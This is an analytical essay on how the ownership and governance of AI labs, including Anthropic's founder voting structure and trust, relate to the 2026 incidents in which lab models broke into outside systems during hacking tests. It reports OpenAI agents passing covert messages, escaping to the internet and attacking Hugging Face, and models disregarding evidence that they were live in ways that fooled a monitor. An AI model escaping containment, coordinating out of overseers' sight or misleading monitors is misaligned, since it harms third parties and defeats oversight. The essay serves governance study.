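Each of the seven founders has one vote within Founder LLC, so any four of them control its 50.1% of the votes in Anthropic, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. That percentage stays the same however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. The founders also vote their personal Class A shares, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts at 1.6% of all votes for each founder after the offering. The seven therefore have about 61% of the votes if they vote together, though they own only about an eighth of the outstanding shares.

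A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by leaving the company, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Once two or fewer founders or their successors remain, the founders' special share starts to expire, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The board will then split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, as KSL reports, which will slow any hostile takeover. The trust will probably become the most powerful body at that stage, because no one else will have a guaranteed majority of votes.

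### The seventh director

The trust fully controls only three of Anthropic's seven board seats, though it is often said to elect four directors. Class A and Class F holders elect another three, so in practice the founders choose them. The trust nominates the seventh director, but HeadTopics reports that the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal, and that the founders will probably control the committee.

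Nasdaq's rules normally require a company's nominating committee to be independent of management. They exempt a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. It uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the nominating committee, which helps the founders limit the trust's power. Anthropic's pay and audit committees still consist entirely of independent directors. The exemption does not cover the audit committee, which matters for internal control because it oversees the company's accounts and auditors.

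The seventh director would hold the deciding vote if the trust lost confidence in the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust cannot dismiss him itself, so its three directors would need one more vote. If the seventh director sided with the founders, the trust could not replace that director without the nominating committee's consent. If the seat were empty, the board could split three to three.

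The trust has already lost its board majority once because of a vacancy. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. In May one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, counted three remaining directors elected by the trust and three elected by the shareholders.

### How the trustees are chosen and paid

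The trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Under the rules Anthropic announced in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect new ones. The company must also notify the trustees of actions that could significantly change it. This gives them time to object or to press their directors to act, but not a veto.

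Each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash, and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, receives another $25,000. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that trustees' pay cannot depend on Anthropic's profits and that they may not own its shares. The aim is to make trustees independent enough to balance the public's interests with shareholders', according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

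Like the trustee of an ownerless power company, Anthropic's trustees have no financial reason to oppose an expensive safety delay or to insist on good auditing. They earn the same whether or not they read the reports. Fama and Jensen's case for supervisors without a financial stake depends on someone being able to remove a bad supervisor, and at Anthropic the other trustees choose who joins and who stays.

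The trustees seem to have help. Anthropic paid the trust $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026, and fees for five trustees over that period would be only about $1.5 million. The rest presumably pays for staff, lawyers and advisers, which would be more support than critics could find at the OpenAI Foundation.

The trustees are less independent of Anthropic's fortunes than the ban on their owning shares suggests. In August 2026 one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Weinberg and Pau, 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes to work for the company may hesitate to annoy the people who run it.

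Shah will also help manage the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock, worth about $55 billion at the offer price. If a delay cut the share price by 10%, Shah would lose no money, but the fund could have $5.5 billion less to give away. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar problem on a larger scale.

The directors the trust elects can own shares. From 2027, outside directors will receive $325,000 in stock and $100,000 in cash a year. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, already holds Anthropic shares worth about $14.6 million at the offer price. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, are the members of the board's safety and risk committee. Their shares give them a reason to prevent fraud and waste, but also a small personal reason to dislike an expensive delay.

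Expertise may matter more than any of these incentives. Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, was a trustee of Anthropic's trust until 2024. Kingston noted that by mid-2026 the trust had only three members: Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Kingston thought they could represent concerns about foreign policy and the economy well, but were less able to represent concerns about losing control of AI, although Bernanke had endorsed a book warning of that danger. Trustees who can't judge a safety test can hire someone to do it, but they still need to recognize when they need that help.

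### Who can overrule the trust?

The trust's designers let a large enough majority of shareholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes this as a kind of failsafe. The required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. This clause was one reason for the suspicion in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

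Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which summarises the charter from before the listing, puts the required majority at 85% of shareholders' votes from November 2024. It also mentions an alternative that required support from 75% of the founders' voting stock. The rule may have changed since, because thezvi reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

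Public shareholders have less than half of the general votes, so they could not use the 85% rule against the founders' wishes even if it still applied. If the founders' special share did not count, the seven founders would still own about 22% of the Class A shares, enough to block an 85% vote among Class A holders.

In a Harvard paper, the law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter call Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's because investors can remove the trust if it goes too far. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that Fried, speaking before Anthropic published its filing, expected trustees to back down before investors used that power. The argument for Anthropic's structure is weaker if the founders and employees hold the power to overrule the trust, because trustees then have more reason to avoid upsetting the company's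 managers than to avoid upsetting its outside investors.

Fried and Reiter's main warning comes from Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, state pension funds sold Unilever shares, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion of market value over the next few months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights.

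The example shows that people without a financial stake can impose large costs on shareholders and still fail. It is weaker evidence that such people are generally harmful, because Fried and Reiter count only three companies with comparable arrangements, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and a boycott over a political dispute is very different from a delay over a failed safety test. Fried also says that the need to win over the trust could slow Anthropic down in a fast-moving business, but a body meant to stop dangerous decisions will sometimes have to slow the company down.

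Employees may not be neutral judges in a dispute between the founders and the trust. Their Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the employees who have pledged the most will have the most influence. Those employees may care more about the mission than a typical shareholder does. But most of OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's might do the same.

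### Founders with both votes and shares

Anthropic's founders are closer than its trustees to the kind of owner Alchian and Demsetz described. At the offer price, each founder held shares worth nearly $20 billion. A fraud that cost the company $1 billion would cost the seven founders about $130 million in total, and they have the votes and the executive jobs to insist on better controls.

Anthropic's founders are also among the people its internal controls should restrain. Dario Amodei is chief executive, his sister Daniela is president and chairs the board, and other founders lead computing and research. Citi Savings and Loans in Ghana had the same weakness before it looked for outside directors.

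Anthropic's seven founders own only an eighth of the company, so they bear only about 13 cents of each dollar it spends. Jensen and Meckling saw such partial ownership as a reason to expect waste, but it also makes safety spending cheaper for the founders than it would be for a sole owner. They have promised to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity, which would leave about $25 million between them from every extra $1 billion in the company's value. Their beliefs about what is good for the world may therefore matter more than their financial stake.

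Those beliefs could favour speed as well as caution. According to thezvi, the filing describes the use of AI to improve AI as the core of Anthropic's plan and warns that the company will lose to rivals if it fails at this. A founder with this belief could support an early release for the sake of the mission, as an OpenAI director could.

Anthropic can cite decisions that gave up revenue, such as limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and choosing not to build image and video generators. The first is better evidence of caution, because the second was partly a way to save computing power, according to the filing. Neither is evidence that the trust restrained the founders, since managers may have wanted both anyway. A clearer test would come if the founders wanted to release a model and the trust's directors did not.

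Anthropic faces outside pressure from its spending commitments as much as from its shareholders. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, of which $69.8 billion is due within a year. At the end of September 2026 it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover the first year's payments even without new revenue. Later payments depend on continued growth, so a long safety delay could become much harder to afford in those years.

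### Labs inside larger companies

Founders also hold most of the power at SpaceX, Google and Meta, but these companies have no trust like Anthropic's. SpaceX owns xAI, the lab that develops Grok, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns the lab Google DeepMind.

| Company | Who holds the votes | What directors must consider | Can outside shareholders force a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Elon Musk has shares with extra votes | The company and its shareholders | Very unlikely while Musk opposes it |
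| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin had just over half in 2025 | The company and its shareholders | Not if both founders oppose it |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg has more than half, with under 15% of the shares | The company and its shareholders | Not if Zuckerberg opposes it |
| Anthropic | The founders have about 61%, but the trust chooses three directors and nominates a fourth | Shareholders, people affected and the public benefit | No, unless some founders or the trust agree |

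Directors of an ordinary company can still pay for safety if they believe it will protect the company from lawsuits, regulation or a damaged reputation. Courts can also hold responsible directors who make no honest effort to set up a system that would warn them of serious wrongdoing, though shareholders seldom win such cases. But unless the company is a public benefit corporation, directors may not knowingly sacrifice shareholders' long-term interests for the public.

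PBC status is not always permanent, however. xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a similar legal form, and gave up that status in 2024.

A lab inside a larger company has no shareholders of its own to press for better controls. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. The parent company's board may also give a lab's risks little attention, as a commercial bank's board sometimes does with microfinance. That danger seems smaller at Google and Meta now that AI is central to their plans, but SpaceX's board also has rockets and satellites to oversee.

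Being part of a rich company has one advantage for the public, because Shavell's problem of companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause is less serious when a parent worth more than $1 trillion can be made to pay. SpaceX, for example, was worth about $1.77 trillion when it listed in June 2026. But a large enough catastrophe would exceed any company's assets, and a parent can often use a subsidiary to limit its liability.

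### Shareholders who warned Meta

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. According to The Straits Times, it had for years resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise these issues at its annual meetings. Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes, so none of their proposals could pass without his support.

In the usual theory, small shareholders leave supervision to someone with a large stake. At Meta, some small shareholders identified a risk, and the largest shareholder could ignore them. With less than 15% of the shares, Zuckerberg bears less than $2.7 billion of an $18 billion settlement, and the other shareholders bear the rest. A large stake gives its holder a reason to supervise, but a holder who also has a majority of the votes can overrule everyone who disagrees.

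It is less certain that the activists' proposals would have protected children. Shareholder proposals in the United States are usually only advisory, and shareholders often use them just to request a report. Meta may also have judged that stricter controls would cost more than an eventual settlement. Its profit in 2024 alone was about $62 billion, so it could tolerate the settlement in exchange for years of faster growth. If so, the problem was profit-seeking owners neglecting harm to others rather than poor supervision on the shareholders' behalf, and some outside shareholders cared more about the harm than the person in control did.

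The founders' votes could also defeat any proposal from a shareholder who raised a similar concern at Anthropic. But Anthropic, unlike Meta, has trustees who can influence the board without winning a shareholder vote, and the shareholder could take the concern to them.

### No frontier lab belongs to its members or to a government

None of the labs that build the most capable models belongs to its customers, its workers or a government, though government investment funds have bought minority stakes in some of them. Half of the usual ranking of ownership forms therefore can't be tested at frontier labs. No frontier lab is purely ownerless either, since even the OpenAI Foundation controls a company with outside shareholders.

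Anthropic's Class E shares are a small step towards member ownership because they give employees votes without requiring them to buy anything. But the shares carry no claim on profits and no general vote, so they do not make employees owners in Hansmann's sense.

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, a government-owned developer, builds the Falcon models, which are less capable than the leading labs' systems. Perhaps the clearest example of a public project is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025 for anyone to use. They also published its training data and methods, so outsiders can look for mistakes that only employees could find at most companies.

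This openness is a form of supervision that does not depend on an owner, but Apertus offers little evidence about how a public frontier lab would behave. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and is far less capable than the leading models. Its developers have not had to decide whether to delay a dangerous system while a rival released one. A government that owned a frontier lab would also have to regulate it, and Konisky and Teodoro's evidence on power plants and waterworks suggests that public ownership does not guarantee compliance with safety rules.

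## Whether ownership explains how well AI labs supervise themselves

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. None of the labs had intended this. The four companies have different owners and boards, but all failed to keep a model inside its test, so the incidents allow a rough comparison of how well they supervise themselves.

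If owners with their own money at stake supervise best, control should be strongest where a powerful person has a fortune in the company, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin do at Google, and the founders do at Anthropic. OpenAI should do worse, because the directors of its Foundation don't personally own the Foundation's 26% stake. If boards and rules can substitute for owners, OpenAI and Anthropic should do better than Google and Meta, because OpenAI has a safety committee and Anthropic has a trust, and neither body depends on the company's profits. If profit-seeking owners neglect harm to others, all four labs should protect their own systems better than other people's, and Google and Meta should take the least care of outsiders because they have no body independent of profits. The last two views predict roughly the same ranking for these labs, so even a clear result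 could not show which is right.

### Seven weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The most serious case was the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 700 of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took part between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately had been leaving one another messages since 12 May, and one had reached the internet by 26 May. An internal team noticed both problems in late May, but the people who later led the security response did not know about the messages or did not understand what they meant.

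More warnings followed. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal service by overloading it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing. Within days the agents found another way to communicate.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and warns staff about dangerous plans. It ran on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. The models in the tests also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be slightly optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the attack, when it knew what to look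 for. The main failure was that nobody had made sure the monitoring covered the most dangerous work.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, reported it to the FBI and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI says an alert about its own systems led it to the agents on 19 July, and that it connected them to Hugging Face the next day. It announced its role on 21 July. But according to the California Attorney General, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In both accounts, Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did.

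Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that he did not know why leading labs weren't analysing their agents' logs, a practice he called "101 of agent monitoring". He had reason to be angry with OpenAI, but Anthropic soon admitted to a similar gap in its monitoring.

OpenAI's July security response began after one of its own services crashed, and the alert on 19 July concerned its own credentials. The attack on Hugging Face apparently set off no alarm at OpenAI. This fits the view that companies mainly notice losses they bear themselves, although any company can monitor its own servers more easily than another company's.

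However, OpenAI did not protect itself well either. The agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and the company later had to delay important training. An owner who cared only about OpenAI's money would also have wanted someone to watch these tests. The intrusion therefore looks more like poor supervision than a decision to risk other people's security for profit.

### One tester's mistake at three labs

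The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta are easier to compare because they had nearly the same cause. All three labs used Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability. Its test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't, and the models attacked real organisations while looking for fictional ones. None of the three labs is known to have noticed at the time.

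| Lab | Who first noticed | Time from intrusion to the lab's discovery | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | About a week after the attack ended | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI identified itself five days later |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement | About three months for an April incident and seven for a January one | Anthropic announced three incidents in July and a fourth in September |
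| Google | Irregular | About two months | Google confirmed the incidents in September, after a newspaper asked |
| Meta | Irregular | Unclear | Meta confirmed the incident in August, after a news report |

Anthropic began to search its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found three incidents the next day. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. Anthropic might therefore have been able to keep the incidents quiet, which makes its announcement the best evidence that any of these labs did more than it had to. But Irregular also knew about the incidents, and Anthropic was a few months away from selling shares to the public. If investors had later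 discovered a hidden intrusion, the damage could have been much greater than from disclosing it.

Google learned of its model's three intrusions in late July. It made sure the affected companies knew and informed federal authorities, but said nothing publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Google thought disclosure unnecessary because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it detected its mistake. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find its security flaws. The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bounty has agreed to let outsiders test its systems.

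Meta confirmed its incident after The Information, a technology news site, reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular and promised a full account once it had the facts, Hindustan Times reported in *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*.

Irregular says it notified all the relevant labs in late July. Anthropic had told Irregular about its own findings on 27 July, so Google and Meta may have learned of their incidents as an indirect result of Anthropic checking its records. None of the three labs, whoever owned them, seems to have supervised its outside tester closely enough. Anthropic did differ in deciding to look for itself, but it did so after the harm had occurred.

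Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. It watched some high-risk tests as they happened but generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards. Sampling works poorly for rare events. In July Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006. Reading a random 1% of those records would have given about a 6% chance of finding at least one of the six, and reading 10% would have given a 47% chance. A bank can learn a lot about its lending from a sample of loan files, but a lab that samples its records may miss a serious incident that appears in only one of them.

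### Two accounts that were too favourable

Anthropic's July search had missed some records. The company found the fourth incident in August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had agreed to investigate, and preparing for its review led to this discovery before the reviewers had done much work. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

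Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning how reliably the models behave as intended. In September it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless. It also found that one type of monitor it had since developed would have missed the most worrying incident, because the monitor accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated, as an auditor might accept a manager's explanation without checking it.

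In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research was accelerating, another error in the company's favour. Anyone who relied on the report, including the trust and the board, could have underestimated how soon stronger controls would be needed.

Both errors made Anthropic look safer than it was. Two errors are too few to show a bias, and Anthropic corrected the first itself. But the company had a trust, independent directors and founders with very large stakes, and apparently none of them caught either error before publication. It may be hard for anyone inside a company to challenge an explanation that suits everyone there.

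### What the committee and the trust are known to have done

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that the Safety and Security Committee, the Foundation committee with power over model releases, would oversee its review of the Hugging Face attack. Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had a role beforehand, or whether OpenAI had told it about the earlier failures. Anthropic's accounts of July and August mention no action by its trust. There is also no public sign that the boards of Alphabet, Google's parent company, or Meta intervened. All of these bodies may have acted in private.

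Separate approval, which Fama and Jensen recommended, works only if the people who approve decisions hear about problems. The warnings in May did not even reach the leaders of OpenAI's security response, so they may never have reached a committee of part-time directors. If so, the committee's legal power to stop a release was useless, and it would not have helped a shareholder who owned half the company either.

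OpenAI's new rules address this problem more directly than a change of ownership would. They specify when staff must pass on a concern and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when the responders needed a reason to stop the test. The rule resembles the German requirement for a second vote on loans, although the responders still work for the company whose tests they may interrupt.

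### Auditors who report to the board

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed a more independent check in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, first published in 2023. He argues that each lab should have a team that is independent of senior management, tests whether the lab's risk controls work, and reports directly to the board. The team would give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and employees could take their concerns to it. Schuett concedes that auditors slow work down, that managers can win them over, and that they can report only the weaknesses they recognise.

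Recognising the gap at OpenAI didn't require much technical skill. An auditor could have listed every place where powerful models ran, checked which of them had monitoring, and found that the cybersecurity tests had none of the monitoring OpenAI relied on elsewhere. An auditor might have had more trouble finding Irregular's error, because both Anthropic and Irregular believed that the environment was closed, and someone would have had to test the connection to learn otherwise.

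There is no clear public evidence that any of the four labs has such a team for AI safety. Alphabet and Meta have internal auditors who answer to a committee of the board, as large listed companies usually do, but it isn't clear that these auditors examine model testing. Anthropic's audit committee oversees its accounts, and OpenAI has not publicly confirmed that it has one. Under OpenAI's main safety policy, its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, which puts the group in the second of the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines. Schuett wants a third line to check how well such a group does its work.

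### Three dismissed researchers

Staff often find problems before auditors do, as OpenAI's team did in May. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Common Dreams, which relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report, an OpenAI spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information, broke company policy and damaged the trust their work depended on. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers".

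Both accounts could be true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule to report a real danger. OpenAI has not identified the information or the organisation, so outsiders cannot judge whether the researchers exposed a risk, a trade secret or both. In an August letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), 15 state attorneys general had demanded that OpenAI protect lawful whistleblowers. It isn't clear whether the law would protect what the researchers did.

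The dismissals' effect on other employees may matter more than who was right, because tips expose so many frauds. If safety staff at OpenAI now believe that reporting to an outsider will get them fired, they will depend on internal channels, which failed in May. The dismissals should have less effect if staff believe the researchers were careless with secrets. An internal auditor with direct access to the board would at least give staff another way to report concerns.

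### California's lawsuit and the outside assessors

On 16 November California sued OpenAI and its Foundation, alleging that they had misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without enough safeguards. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development first, and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI had reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

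California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court found that the company and the Foundation had each committed 80 violations, they would owe $400,000 in total. Even if it counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face attack as a violation by both, they would owe $85 million, less than 0.01% of the $1.25 trillion at which OpenAI has been raising money. Penalties of that size would give OpenAI's owners little reason to pay for better controls. The state's other demands could matter much more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

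OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major lab had identified. The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta partly support this, but those labs' models used a connection that someone had left open by mistake. OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment, and OpenAI had received warnings for weeks. OpenAI also said that it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and set up a way to identify misbehaving agents.

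That same week OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.
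- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study models during training to help OpenAI's researchers correct faults.

The assessors can receive unreleased models, source code and training data, and can talk to the staff responsible, which is much more access than outsiders usually get. However, OpenAI agrees to the scope of each assessment, and Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. An internal auditor would have a permanent right to look at everything and could complain to the board if a manager refused.

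OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under a nonbinding White House accord on advanced AI, which includes independent assessments of the company's safety controls. Still, outside assessment came after a public failure and pressure from state and federal governments, and neither the Foundation nor the shareholders are known to have asked for it.

### A safety ranking that includes ownership

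Besides the handful of accidents, a ranking by outsiders offers another way to compare labs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI, grades the leading companies in its AI Safety Index. In the July 2025 edition, a year before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI received a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta each a D.

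We would expect this order if missions and trusts improved safety, but using it as evidence that they do is partly circular. One of the index's governance measures is the company's structure and mandate, so a lab can gain marks for having a public-interest structure even if it changes nothing. A fair test would remove that measure and compare the remaining grades. Even those grades depend heavily on what companies publish, which favours a lab that publishes good policies over one that follows them without publicising it.

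The index also did not predict which lab would have the worst incident. OpenAI ranked second and had a published safety policy and a good deal of monitoring, but it had not applied that monitoring to the tests that went wrong.

### Competition, money and beliefs

All four labs may have had weak controls because they were racing one another. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei called in September for AI development to slow down, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. President Trump rejected limits because he was more worried about losing America's lead over China. Amodei, Altman and Musk head labs with very different ownership structures, so their agreement suggests that they were under similar pressure.

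Anthropic's experience shows how speed can weaken controls. By the spring of 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than its staff could check them. It stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month in April, and found problems in more than 10% of them. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. But the April pause came before any of the incidents were public, so caution was still possible under competition. Competition can explain why all four labs had similar failures, but not why Anthropic announced its incidents while Google didn't announce its own.

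The need for investors' money explains less. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on outside capital, while Google and Meta can pay for most of their research from their other businesses. If needing money made labs careless or secretive, Google and Meta should have done better, but their models got out too, and they told the public less. OpenAI's more serious failure is consistent with financial pressure, but monitoring a few more tests would probably have cost little for a company of its size.

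Employees who own shares may prefer not to damage the price, but shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale, many of its employees signed a letter calling for labs to coordinate on the pace of development. If OpenAI's account of what its three researchers shared is correct, they risked their jobs and probably valuable equity. Owning shares may still discourage quieter people. In the warnings of May and June, the known problem is that staff misjudged what they had seen or failed to pass it on. There is no evidence that anyone hid it to protect the share price.

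Leaders' beliefs are harder to rule out as an explanation. According to the Los Angeles Times, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that the future will be safer if power over AI is widely distributed. OpenAI has also suggested that broad release can make AI safer. Anthropic's leaders have put more emphasis on slowing down. They also designed Anthropic's trust, so their beliefs could have produced both the trust and the quick announcement in July. Comparisons of Danish foundation-owned companies have the same problem.

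Weak regulation may be the best explanation for what the labs had in common. Owners of nuclear reactors face an inspector who can shut them down, but no American regulator had to approve these tests. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing and containment standards and a duty to disclose incidents. California penalises a lab that breaks its own published safety framework. But Not For Private Gain says the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with that law mainly covers released models, while its older and stricter policy also covers models used inside the company. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a model OpenAI never meant to release.

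### How much four labs can show

If the four labs were ranked by how openly they reported their incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two with a nonprofit or trust above or beside the company, would probably take the top two places. That result would be weak evidence that ownership matters, even though it fits the theory perfectly, because a random ranking would put those two labs on top one time in six.

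More incidents at the same four labs would not show whether ownership explains why OpenAI and Anthropic were more open than Google and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic are also younger, depend on outside investors and have founders who set out to make AI safe, and any of these differences could be the reason. OpenAI also had less choice about being open than Anthropic, because the victim in its case had already gone to the FBI.

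The number of known incidents is an even poorer guide because, as with fraud, a low count may reflect either good control or little effort to look. Anthropic found four incidents after searching hundreds of millions of records, and OpenAI told California about more than 80 losses of control. Google and Meta have published no comparable search.

Irregular's mistake is the closest thing to a fair test of ownership's effect, because it exposed three labs with different owners to almost the same risk in the same year. All three missed it, which is modest evidence that ownership made little difference to prevention. The labs differed mainly in how they responded, and only Anthropic is known to have found its own incidents.

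Changes within one lab could eventually provide better evidence. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026, but its founders and trust remain in place. If it takes much longer to announce its next serious incident than it did in July, stock market pressure would be one plausible reason. Another would be that its lawyers had new rules to consider.
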